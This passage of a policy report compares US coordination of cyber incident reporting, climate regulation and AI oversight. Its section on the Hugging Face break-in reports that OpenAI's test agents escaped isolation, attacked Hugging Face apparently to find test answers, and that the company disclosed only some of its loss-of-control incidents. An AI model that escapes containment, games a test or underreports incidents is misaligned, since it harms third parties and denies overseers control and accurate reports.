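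Each agency also wants different information. The banking supervisor wants a quick warning in case the trouble spreads to other banks, and accepts a telephone call. The SEC wants a public statement of how the attack is likely to affect the business. The health department asks how many patients the breach affected and what data the criminals took. CISA will want technical details that could help other companies defend themselves. None of the other three reports would clearly count as substantially similar to CISA's, so the company might have to file all four even if the agencies had agreements with each other.

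The public statement can conflict with the purpose of the confidential reports. It informs investors, but it may also show the criminals how much harm they have done while the company is still trying to remove them. The Attorney General can allow a delay, but only for serious risks to national security or public safety. In November 2023 a criminal group complained to the SEC that one of its victims had not disclosed the attack. The SEC's deadline had not yet taken effect, but the group understood that a disclosure rule could pressure a company to pay.

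Companies described similar problems at a GAO panel of six industry representatives in July 2026, which Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* summarises. Some finance representatives said a single incident could require reports to the credit union regulator within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours under its proposed rule, and to the SEC within four business days, each with its own definition. Healthcare representatives described the same problem with the health privacy rules. The GAO chose the participants from organisations that had already commented on CISA's proposal or on harmonisation, so they were more likely than most to have complaints.

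### The state of harmonisation in 2026

GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (July 2026) identified 117 federal cybersecurity regulations, of which 80 had the same kind of reporting requirement as at least one other. They came from 37 agencies and covered nine sectors, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The total is not directly comparable with the 45 requirements counted in 2023, because GAO also included rules that require security plans and audits.

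They also don't show that a company has to do 80 things twice. Two agencies may both require security plans, but from different companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* cautions that it's unclear how many facilities fall under overlapping requirements, and that a common system could lose the benefits of reports designed for one sector. The bank in the example would gain little from a common deadline that made its supervisor wait 72 hours for a report.

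The main waste is that the same staff must supply the same facts in several formats while they are trying to restore the hospitals' computers. A shared form could reduce that without changing who is responsible for what. The electricity industry already does this on a small scale. Utilities can use the Energy Department's form for reports they must file under the industry's security standards, according to Ampyx Cyber. The European Union has a similar problem and is planning a single reporting point.

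CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule. A lapse in the department's funding then delayed meetings with companies until June 2026, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and it was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). More than four years after Congress acted, companies still report to CISA voluntarily, apart from some covered by sector rules, such as those for electricity and pipelines.

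Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the CIRCIA rule fit existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The rule's text was not public when the review began, as *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes, so companies could not check his claim.

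The rule can only align CISA's requirement with the others. Statutes set some of the other deadlines, including the 60 days for patients' data, and only Congress can change those. A single reporting law would need the consent of at least three House committee chairs, because Energy and Commerce handles health privacy, Financial Services handles banks and the SEC, and Homeland Security handles CISA. In 2024 Peters and a Republican colleague, James Lankford, instead proposed a bill that would have put the National Cyber Director in charge of a committee of regulators, including independent commissions such as the SEC, to work out common requirements. A Senate committee approved the bill, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress.

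## Climate change: select committees, climate offices and climate ministries

Congress never set up the select committee on cybersecurity that the Solarium Commission wanted, but the House had already created one for climate change. That committee could hold hearings but not write bills. The climate bill that the House passed in 2009 came from an older committee under a new chair, and it never passed the Senate. Since then, presidents have made most federal emissions rules through agencies acting under older statutes, and later presidents have undone many of those rules. Britain and Germany instead wrote emissions limits into law and made ministers responsible for meeting them.

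### A committee that could not write bills

When Democrats took control of the House in January 2007, about half a dozen committees shared energy policy. Philip Clapp, the head of an environmental group, partly blamed this "balkanized" jurisdiction for the House's failure to change course, ENR reported. The most important committee was Energy and Commerce, which handled both air pollution and energy supply. Its chairman, John Dingell, represented a district near Detroit and was close to the car industry.

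Speaker Nancy Pelosi wanted to move faster than Dingell did, and proposed a Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming. According to *Pelosi's first band of climate 'misfits'* (Bravender, 2018), she said from the start that it would not write bills, to avoid provoking the committees that did, but Dingell still called it "about as useful as a fish with feathers". The House created it on 8 March 2007 by 269 votes to 150. The American Prospect instead attributes the committee's inability to write bills to Dingell and his allies, who it says had "neutered" the committee in a defeat for Pelosi.

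Pelosi appointed Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, as chairman. By the end of 2010, the committee had held 80 hearings and briefings in rooms borrowed from other committees, though never from Energy and Commerce. Its lack of jurisdiction was an advantage, because nobody could object that a subject belonged to another committee. A former aide told Bravender, "We could have any hearing on any topic at any time."

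Markey's former staff credit the committee with helping to pass stricter fuel economy standards in 2007 and the House climate bill in 2009. Rick Boucher, a senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce at the time, was "hard-pressed to identify anything it accomplished" and said that his own committee did the work on the bill. Both sides were defending their own records. But Markey himself legislated as a member of Energy and Commerce, where he chaired the subcommittee on energy and the environment.

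Republicans let the select committee lapse after they won the House in 2010. Its senior Republican, James Sensenbrenner, had wanted to keep it to investigate President Obama's climate policies, but his party's leaders refused. Democrats ran a similar committee, also without power over bills, from 2019 to 2023. Some members of Congress now want select committees on AI.

### A new chairman for an old committee

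Henry Waxman of California, the second-ranking Democrat on Energy and Commerce, challenged Dingell for the chair soon after the November 2008 election. Dingell had led the committee's Democrats since 1981, and the party normally gave chairs to the longest-serving member. The party's steering committee backed Waxman by 25 votes to 22, according to Hunton & Williams' *House Gives Nod to Waxman as New Chairman* (2008), and the next day the full House Democratic caucus confirmed him by 137 to 122. Pelosi publicly stayed out of the contest, but Roll Call's *Waxman Defeats Dingell for Gavel* (2008) notes that one of her closest allies helped run Waxman's campaign.

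The contest was about more than climate, as Waxman also criticised Dingell's leadership on health care. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Dingell had received more than $300,000 from the energy industry in 2007 and 2008. Dingell and Boucher did publish a draft bill to limit emissions in October 2008, but it would have required only small cuts before 2020 and came 21 months after Pelosi announced the select committee.

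Waxman's committee approved a climate bill six months after he won the chair. The committee's jurisdiction had not changed, so the number of committees cannot explain the earlier delay. A larger Democratic majority and a president who wanted a bill also helped, so it is hard to say how much Waxman's victory contributed.

### Nine committees and 219 votes

The American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman-Markey, would have limited emissions from most of the economy. The government would have issued a set number of permits each year, and power companies, refiners and large factories would have needed one for every tonne they emitted. They could have traded permits, so that cuts took place where they were cheapest. The number of permits would have fallen over time, reducing covered emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below it by 2050.

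The House sent the American Clean Energy and Security Act to Energy and Commerce as the primary committee and to eight others, which covered foreign affairs, finance, education, science, transport, natural resources, agriculture and taxes. Energy and Commerce approved it by 33 votes to 25 on 21 May 2009. Speaker Nancy Pelosi gave the other committees until 19 June to act, and any that missed the date risked losing its part of the bill (Ecological Society of America, 2009). None of the eight sent back its own version (U.S. Congress, *American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009*, 2009). Pelosi took the bill away from two of them on 5 June and from the other six on 19 June.

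Most of the chairs settled for less than a vote in committee. Waxman's bill absorbed the text of the Science Committee's own climate bill (House Committee on Science and Technology, 2009). Other chairs exchanged letters with Waxman, which the House printed in its official record. In such letters, a chair usually agrees not to delay a bill, and the primary committee acknowledges that this does not weaken the other committee's claim to the subject.

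Collin Peterson, the Minnesota Democrat who chaired the Agriculture Committee, held out for more. His main demand concerned offsets, which let a power company cover some of its emissions under the bill by paying someone outside the system to cut theirs. For example, a farmer might stop ploughing a field so that the soil stored more carbon, then sell a credit for each tonne stored. If the farmer had planned to stop ploughing anyway, the credit does not help the climate, because the power company emits an extra tonne and nobody emits less. The official who certifies the credits therefore largely decides how much the bill reduces emissions.

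Farm groups wanted the Department of Agriculture, not EPA, to pay farmers for emissions cuts and certify them. On 19 June, the committee's deadline, Waxman proposed that the department make the payments and EPA certify the cuts, but the farm groups refused (*Farm groups reject Waxman's offer to have USDA make carbon-credit payments*, 2009). On 23 June he gave the department the whole job for farms and forests. Peterson's 49-page amendment also stopped EPA, for several years, from counting land cleared abroad when it judged the emissions from ethanol. Grist (2009) complained that almost all the compromises had come at Waxman's expense.

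Peterson won all this after his committee had lost its formal hold on the bill. Committee members can still vote against a bill after a deadline has ended their committee's hold on it. Peterson had threatened to block this one, and many farm-state Democrats shared his doubts. The House passed it on 26 June by 219 to 212, with 44 Democrats against and eight Republicans in favour. It would have failed if four supporters had changed sides.

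The dispute over offsets was about jurisdiction, but also about which agency would manage them better. Environmental groups thought EPA was more likely to reject false credits, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Handing Primary Control of Offsets to USDA*. Supporters of the deal could answer that the Department of Agriculture already had offices in most farming counties and knew what farmers normally did, which officials must know to tell whether a change is new. Peterson said that farm members "speak a little different language". The bill never became law, so there is no evidence on which agency would have done better.

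### Why the bill died in the Senate

The Senate never voted on Waxman-Markey. Its environment committee approved a similar bill in November 2009 while the committee's Republicans stayed away. John Kerry, Lindsey Graham and Joseph Lieberman then tried to write a bill that could attract votes from both parties, but Graham, the only Republican among them, left the talks in April 2010. In July the majority leader, Harry Reid, gave up on passing a climate bill.

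The division of climate policy among committees did hinder legislation in the Senate. The chairs of at least four committees (environment, energy, foreign relations and agriculture) expected a say, and the finance committee also claimed a share because permits were worth money. But the earlier Lieberman-Warner climate bill went through only the environment committee and still failed. In June 2008 a motion to end debate on it got 48 votes to 36, 12 short of the 60 needed. Senators who agreed on a policy could also overcome a split between committees. In 2009 two Senate committees wrote rival health bills, Majority Leader Harry Reid combined them, and the result passed that December with exactly 60 votes.

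Region and industry explain more. Many of the 44 House Democrats who voted no came from places that mined coal, burned it for power or depended on farming. Members from such places had more weight in the Senate, where thinly populated states have as many votes as large ones. In August 2009, ten Democratic senators from industrial states warned that they could not support a bill that sent factory jobs abroad. Party mattered too, because Republicans who might once have bargained faced voters who increasingly opposed any limit on emissions. Without Republican votes, Democrats needed 60 senators of their own to end a filibuster, and they had that many only briefly in 2009 and early 2010.

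Because the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, these objections were enough to block it, though it might not have had even 50. In 2022 the Senate passed a large climate law by 51 to 50, using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. That law paid companies and households to cut emissions instead of capping emissions, so it also avoided the costs that had divided Democrats in 2009.

The turf fights seem to have affected the contents of Waxman-Markey more than whether it passed. The 2010 election ended its chances. Republicans who had campaigned against the policy now controlled the House, as a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out. In April 2011 the House voted 255 to 172 to take away EPA's power to regulate greenhouse gases, though the Senate did not agree.

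### A climate office in the White House

Obama had meanwhile tried to coordinate the executive branch. In December 2008 his transition team named Carol Browner, who had run EPA under President Clinton, as assistant to the president for energy and climate change (*President-Elect Barack Obama Announces Key Members of Energy and Environment Team*). The post did not require Senate approval and gave her no legal power over any agency. Freeman and Rossi explain that such advisers have influence because they are close to the president, which makes officials reluctant to ignore them.

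The main tasks of Browner's office were to help the climate bill through Congress and to get agencies to act together. The bill failed, but the office's work with agencies produced the joint rules for cars, the strongest example of coordination in American climate policy. Browner left in early 2011, the White House gave the office's work to its domestic policy staff, and in April Congress barred spending on her old post. President Biden created a similar office in 2021, and President Trump abolished it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

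The National Cyber Director's office was created by statute, which makes it harder to abolish. But a statute does not guarantee influence. Browner's position had no statute, yet she achieved an agreement that few coordinators have matched, helped by a president who wanted it.

Obama's agencies made a good deal of climate policy without new legislation. Sunstein (2018), in *Changing Climate Change, 2009-2016*, argues that they cut emissions dramatically using existing powers, "with the aid of market forces". Sunstein ran the White House office that reviewed the rules, so he was judging work he had taken part in. One of those market forces was cheap natural gas, which would have displaced some coal under any president.

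### One set of car rules from two agencies

By 2009 carmakers faced the prospect of three sets of rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had set fuel economy standards, in miles per gallon, under a 1975 law. EPA was about to limit greenhouse gases, in grams per mile, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that the Clean Air Act covered them. California had its own greenhouse gas limits, which 13 other states had adopted. In May 2009 Obama announced that the two federal agencies would write their standards together.

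The two federal standards measured nearly the same thing. Burning a gallon of petrol releases about 8,900 grams of carbon dioxide, so a car that travels 35.5 miles on a gallon emits about 250 grams per mile. Those were the targets for the average new vehicle in 2016. The agencies could therefore convert one standard into the other, which would be impossible for, say, a safety standard and a privacy standard.

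The two standards still did not match exactly because the statutes differed. EPA could give a company credit for air conditioners that leaked less refrigerant, a greenhouse gas, but NHTSA could not, because reducing these leaks saves no fuel. The agencies therefore set the fuel economy standard slightly lower, at about 34.1 miles per gallon, so that companies could build one fleet that met both.

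Differences in penalties caused another difficulty. A company that missed NHTSA's standard could pay a fine instead of complying, as some European makers of powerful cars had done for years. The Clean Air Act does not allow this. The agencies agreed on easier temporary limits for companies that sold few cars, as Freeman and Rossi describe. They also let companies save and borrow credits over the same number of years under both programmes, and used one set of tests and reports.

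GAO's *Vehicle Fuel Economy* (2010) found that EPA and NHTSA had shared staff and data and that each had real influence on both standards. Part of the gain was expertise, because Congress had barred NHTSA from spending money to raise its standards from 1996 to 2001, while EPA kept building up its engineering staff and testing laboratory. According to Green Car Reports' description of a book by the former EPA official Margo Oge, the agencies clashed because NHTSA's analysts expected stricter standards to add more to the price of a car than EPA's did.

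The agreement was possible partly because of luck. *The Obama Administration's National Auto Policy* (Freeman 2011) lists a new president, a car industry in crisis, the Supreme Court's decision and general exhaustion after thirty years of disputes. General Motors and Chrysler depended on government loans and were in no position to fight. They also feared that California's rules would take effect in many states, and a single national standard was better for them than rules that varied by state. The companies signed letters promising not to sue over the new standards, and California agreed to treat a car that met them as meeting its own. Freeman worked in Browner's office during the negotiations, but GAO, which had no such stake, also judged the collaboration a success.

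Nothing required EPA and NHTSA to work together. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* reports that agencies begin most joint policymaking without a formal duty to do so. GAO warned in 2010 that the two agencies might not be able to repeat the process and recommended a written agreement. They instead described their method in later notices and rules, and GAO accepted that.

The Environmental Protection Agency and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote joint rules again, for heavy trucks, in 2011 and 2016. For cars sold from 2017 to 2025, they worked to a headline target of 54.5 miles per gallon. The Los Angeles Times' *The road to new fuel economy standards was not smooth* reported that California again helped push the companies to agree. The Center for Progressive Reform objected that the number came out of a month of haggling between the White House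 and carmakers. The law required the agencies to work out the strictest feasible standard from evidence and then ask the public to comment. The White House had used bargaining to get everyone to take part, which weakened the claim that the standard came from the agencies' own analysis.

### How the programme came apart

In 2020, under the next administration, EPA and NHTSA used the same joint format to weaken the standards, cutting the yearly improvement they required from about 5 percent to 1.5 percent. They also tried to stop California from setting its own limits, relying on a reading of the 1975 fuel economy law that *State Authority to Regulate Mobile Source Greenhouse Gas Emissions, Part 1* (Dotson 2019) calls expansive.

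The partnership between EPA and NHTSA had become lopsided by the time of the SAFE Vehicles Rule. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Concerns About the Process Used for the SAFE Vehicles Rule* (2021), EPA's leaders left the modelling and most of the drafting to NHTSA and bypassed parts of EPA's usual process. The rule still carried both agencies' names, so outsiders could not tell from its form that EPA's engineers had done little of the work.

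American Action Forum noted that in 2021, under President Biden, EPA and NHTSA proposed their standards in two separate documents with different timetables. Electric cars had made the two statutes harder to reconcile, because EPA could set limits that assumed companies would sell many of them, while the fuel economy law forbids NHTSA to take them into account when it sets its standards. A common unit was no longer enough to align the standards once the two laws allowed different ways of meeting the target.

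EPA no longer regulates greenhouse gases from vehicles. Its authority to do so depended on its 2009 finding that these gases endanger public health and welfare, because the Clean Air Act requires EPA to regulate vehicle pollutants that do. EPA withdrew this "endangerment finding" on 12 February 2026. The rule withdrawing it took effect on 20 April and removed every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles from the 2012 model year on, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests* (Jones, 2026). The rule kept limits on conventional pollutants such as soot.

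Massachusetts, California and others asked a federal court in March to restore the endangerment finding, and the case was still pending on 19 November (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). Environmental and health groups sued separately in June over the procedure EPA had used for the repeal (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). If the government wins on the meaning of the statute, a later president could not reverse the repeal without an act of Congress.

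Freeman and Rossi value overlap as insurance in case one agency fails, and NHTSA's law still requires fuel economy standards. But in July 2025 Congress cut the fine for missing them to zero. The overlap was also weak insurance because both agencies answer to the same president, who can relax both programmes at once.

### Britain: a law that outlived its ministry

Britain began with much wider agreement in 2008, when the House of Commons passed the Climate Change Act by 463 votes to 3. The Act required an 80 percent cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2050. In 2019 the target became net zero, meaning that the country must remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits. The government must also set a limit on emissions for each five-year period, called a carbon budget, about 12 years before the period starts. The lead time is meant to keep the next election from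 influencing the decision.

An independent committee of experts, now called the Climate Change Committee, recommends the level of each budget and reports to Parliament every year on progress. It cannot order a ministry to do anything, but ministers must answer its annual reports and publish their reasons if they reject its advice on a budget. In 2011 the Treasury and the business ministry resisted the budget it recommended for the mid-2020s. They could do so in private, but the government could not have rejected the recommendation without explaining why in public. The prime minister accepted the figure but promised a review, which left it unchanged in 2014.

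In October 2008 the government had also created a Department of Energy and Climate Change, which took over energy policy from the business ministry and climate policy from the environment ministry. This made one minister responsible for settling disputes between cheap power and low emissions. In July 2016 a new prime minister, Theresa May, merged the department into a larger business ministry, and campaigners feared that climate would become a lower priority.

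The legal duties passed to the new minister, and the committee kept reporting. The merged ministry adopted the net zero target in 2019, and emissions kept falling. In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans to meet its carbon budgets were unlawful and told ministers to improve them. Between the two rulings, in 2023, another prime minister re-created a separate energy and climate ministry. The ministry's name and structure seem to have mattered less than the legal duties, the regular reports and the possibility of a lawsuit.

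It is harder to say how much the Act itself cut emissions. Emissions fell to about half their 1990 level by 2022, and Britain met its first three carbon budgets. But the largest cuts came from closing coal power stations, which European pollution rules and a carbon tax had made expensive to run. Emissions from homes and cars fell much less. The energy minister is legally responsible for the national total, but the transport and housing ministries control many of the policies that determine it.

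The Act also depends on continued support in Parliament, which can repeal it like any other law. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it.

### Germany: a budget for each ministry

Germany's Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 made individual ministries answerable for emissions in sectors such as transport, buildings, industry and farming, and set annual limits for most of them. If a sector exceeded its limit, the minister in charge had three months to propose an emergency programme. A council of experts checked the figures and the programme. In 2021 the constitutional court ruled that the Act did too little to plan for the years after 2030, and parliament tightened the targets.

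Transport soon exceeded its limit, emitting about 148 million tonnes in 2021 when 145 million were allowed. The transport minister, Volker Wissing, proposed a programme in July 2022, but it fell so far short of the law's requirements that the experts declined to assess it in detail. Transport exceeded its limit again in 2022 and 2023, by more each time. In April 2024 Wissing warned that obeying the law might mean banning weekend driving, and he urged parliament to change the law.

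Parliament made the change within weeks, and it took effect that July. The experts still publish figures for each sector, but they no longer require any minister to act. The government must respond only if forecasts show two years in a row that the country as a whole will emit too much by 2030, and the cabinet then decides together what to do.

Supporters reasonably argued that it is wasteful to force an expensive cut in transport if a power station can make the same cut cheaply. But when the whole cabinet is responsible, a minister whose sector is failing can wait for colleagues to make up the difference. The old rule made it clear whose sector was failing, which most coordinators don't manage to do. It couldn't make Wissing produce an adequate plan, because the other parties in the coalition needed his party's votes.

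Germany also moved climate policy between ministries. In 2021 a new government gave most of it to the economics ministry, and in 2025 the next one returned it to the environment ministry.

### What comparative research finds

Dubash and colleagues (2021), in *National climate institutions complement targets and policies*, compared Australia, Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They argue that targets and individual policies need institutions that can coordinate ministries, build agreement between groups that gain and groups that lose, and plan for the long term. Bodies designed specifically for climate were uncommon. Most governments added the subject to existing ministries, so officials with other priorities decided how much attention it got.

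The same body can also work differently in different countries. In the United States and Australia, where the parties were deeply divided over climate, governments created institutions that their successors dismantled. Britain's institutions lasted longer because both main parties had supported them. Dubash and colleagues therefore recommend building on a country's existing politics and administration rather than copying one model everywhere.

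Eight countries are too few to separate the effect of an institution from the politics that produced it. Britain's committee may have held ministers to their targets, or ministers may have tolerated the committee because they already accepted the targets. The 2025 promise to repeal the Act could eventually provide better evidence by showing whether the Act can protect the targets once one of the main parties no longer wants them.

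## AI in US agencies: existing powers and no lead regulator

US agencies have no statute for AI like the old, broad one that let them regulate greenhouse gases for a while, after the Supreme Court read it to cover those gases. Congress has passed only narrow laws on AI, such as one from 2025 that makes websites remove intimate images, real or AI-made, posted without the consent of the person shown. Agencies therefore rely mostly on powers they already had, as they did with biotechnology, and there is no lead agency. Presidents have tried to direct the work through executive orders. An order can tell agencies how to use their powers but cannot add to them, and the next president can revoke it.

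### Who can do what

| Body | What it can do about AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Sue companies for unfair or deceptive conduct | Cannot require approval before a model's release |
| Sector regulators, such as the FDA | Apply their rules to products that use AI | Often cannot question the company that made the model |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | Test models and write guidance | Needs the company's consent |
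| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Warn and help companies | Cannot make most companies improve their security |
| Justice Department | Prosecute crimes that people commit with AI, and challenge state laws in court | Does not set safety standards |
| States | Sue under consumer law and pass AI laws of their own | Congress can override their laws |

The FTC has the widest reach because its general power covers most industries. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after the company's system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. How aggressively the FTC uses this power depends on who leads the agency. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, it cancelled the order, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation.

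Sector regulators know the most about particular uses of AI. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use it, and a lender must give a rejected applicant its reasons even if software made the decision. Regulators' power over the companies that supply the software varies. Banking supervisors can examine some of the technology firms that serve banks, which might include a chatbot's supplier. The credit union regulator cannot examine the firms that serve credit unions, and GAO, Congress's auditor, has urged Congress to give it that power.

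The Center for AI Standards and Innovation specialises in the models themselves but has very little legal power. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, under voluntary agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. If a test finds a dangerous ability, the Center can advise the company and other officials, but it has no power of its own to stop the release.

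### The 2023 order and its revocation

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an order that gave about 150 tasks to more than 50 federal bodies. Many of the tasks were to write reports or guidance. Biden also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry's role in national defence, to require developers of the most powerful models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans and safety test results. The department proposed a detailed rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

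Agencies had a poor record of carrying out earlier AI requirements. In a 2023 study, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University checked 45 requirements from one statute and two executive orders that Trump had signed in his first term. Using public information, they could confirm that agencies had carried out fewer than 40 percent of them. Nearly half of the agencies they examined had not published the required list of their own uses of AI. Some agencies may have met other requirements without publishing evidence of it, so the share carried out may be higher than the study could confirm.

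Agencies seem to have done better with Biden's order. GAO reported in September 2024 that they had carried out all 13 of the management and hiring requirements it examined. These were not the hardest tasks in the order, but its deadlines and the White House council it created to follow progress probably helped. Trump could still end the duty on developers on his own, because Congress had never written it into law.

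### Federal agencies against state laws

States had meanwhile begun to pass their own laws. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to work against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the department set it up the next month. He told the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most burdensome and make the states that had them ineligible for some broadband money. The FTC was to explain when a state law conflicts with the federal ban on deception, and the FCC was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models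 that would override state requirements.

Trump's effort to have federal agencies override state AI laws resembles Clinton's 1997 internet policy, which also used federal coordination to limit regulation. But Clinton mostly needed agencies to hold back, whereas agencies need authority from Congress to override state laws.

The FCC's authority is the most doubtful. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, has argued that it has a role in displacing burdensome state AI laws. Representative Frank Pallone replied at a House hearing in early 2026 that "Congress has not given the agency that power", according to Route Fifty's *House hearings highlight AI divides*. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 does let the FCC override state rules that prevent a company from offering telecommunications services. A state law that stopped a telephone company from using AI to run its network might fall under that provision,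 but a law on how a developer tests its models is much less likely to. A chatbot also looks more like an information service than a telecommunications service, so the FCC probably has no more power to displace state AI laws than it has to displace state net neutrality laws.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told another House hearing that the order acknowledged the need for Congress to act. He argued that complying with 50 sets of state rules would be hardest for small companies. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, replied that states should experiment while there was no federal framework. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, wanted separate federal and state "lanes", with Congress going first.

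It was unclear which existing laws applied to AI. In February 2026 Obernolte and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, asked GAO, Congress's auditor, to review federal and state laws on AI, including general laws that officials could apply to it, according to Route Fifty's *Republican lawmakers ask GAO to review current AI regulatory landscape*. Their letter mentioned a 2020 White House memorandum on how agencies should regulate AI. In it, the White House had asked agencies for much the same information, namely their legal powers over the technology, but the Stanford researchers found that most had not published a response.

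### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. The test was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the company's AI agents, systems that use models and tools to do tasks with little human direction, got out. According to California's later complaint, summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had apparently been looking for the answers to the test and had reached five customer datasets.

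OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. No general federal rule required it to tell any agency, partly because CISA had not finished its rule on reporting cyberattacks. California's new law might have required a report to the state, but most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a developer's test designed to provoke it.

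OpenAI published a report on 26 August. By 30 September it had notified 100 outside organisations whose security its models had bypassed or whose services they might have disrupted, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

Congress was among the first to ask questions about the Hugging Face breach. On 3 August the House committee that handles cybersecurity asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing (Reuters, *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach*, 2026). In September members of a Senate homeland security subcommittee also wrote to him (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). Republican and Democratic senators sent separate queries (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened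 an investigation and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Committees can compel documents and testimony, but they cannot fine a company or order it to change its practices.

State officials had more power to punish. On 24 August Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI (CNN, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He wanted to know whether the company's safety controls and oversight had broken the state's consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th.

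The FTC began a wider inquiry into AI companies over the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

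California sued OpenAI on 16 November under two laws that are not specific to AI. These are the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, and that it admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

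### Many investigators and one missing power

Alabama, California and the FTC were all asking whether OpenAI's safeguards met the standard set by consumer law, and members of both chambers of Congress wanted an account of the same events. The company had to answer each of them separately while it was still working out what its models had done.

This duplication had benefits as well as drawbacks. Alabama's subpoena came seven weeks before the FTC's, and California's investigators obtained a count of incidents about three times the public count. A single investigator might have acted later or accepted less information.

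However, no federal body had authority to decide beforehand whether the test was safe enough to run. A company needs permission from the FDA to test a new drug on people and from the NRC to operate a reactor. OpenAI needed no permission to train models in hacking skills or to decide how well to isolate them, and no federal inspector could have ordered it to stop. The FTC can investigate whether a company deceived or harmed consumers. Prosecutors can use the federal hacking law, but they would have to show that a person meant to break in, which is difficult when agents seem to have acted on their own. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could have examined the models only if OpenAI had agreed.

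The reporting duty Biden imposed would not have filled this gap either. It might have warned the Commerce Department earlier, but the department would still have had no power to stop the test. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

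In effect, California is asking a judge to do part of this job after the event. It wants court orders that would make OpenAI, but no other company, change how it develops and tests models. It also wants the company's profits from the alleged violations and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. California courts can instead count each person a company misled, which could make the total far larger.

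### A reporting duty without a penalty

In late September leading developers signed an accord with Trump that committed them to more internal oversight and independent audits. The accord is not legally binding, though Trump has called it "morally binding". On 4 October he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. He had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, the national intelligence director, chairs it, and the other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, a senior Pentagon official and the head of the government's personnel office. None of the four runs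 the Commerce Department, which houses the Center that tests models, or the Department of Homeland Security, which houses CISA.

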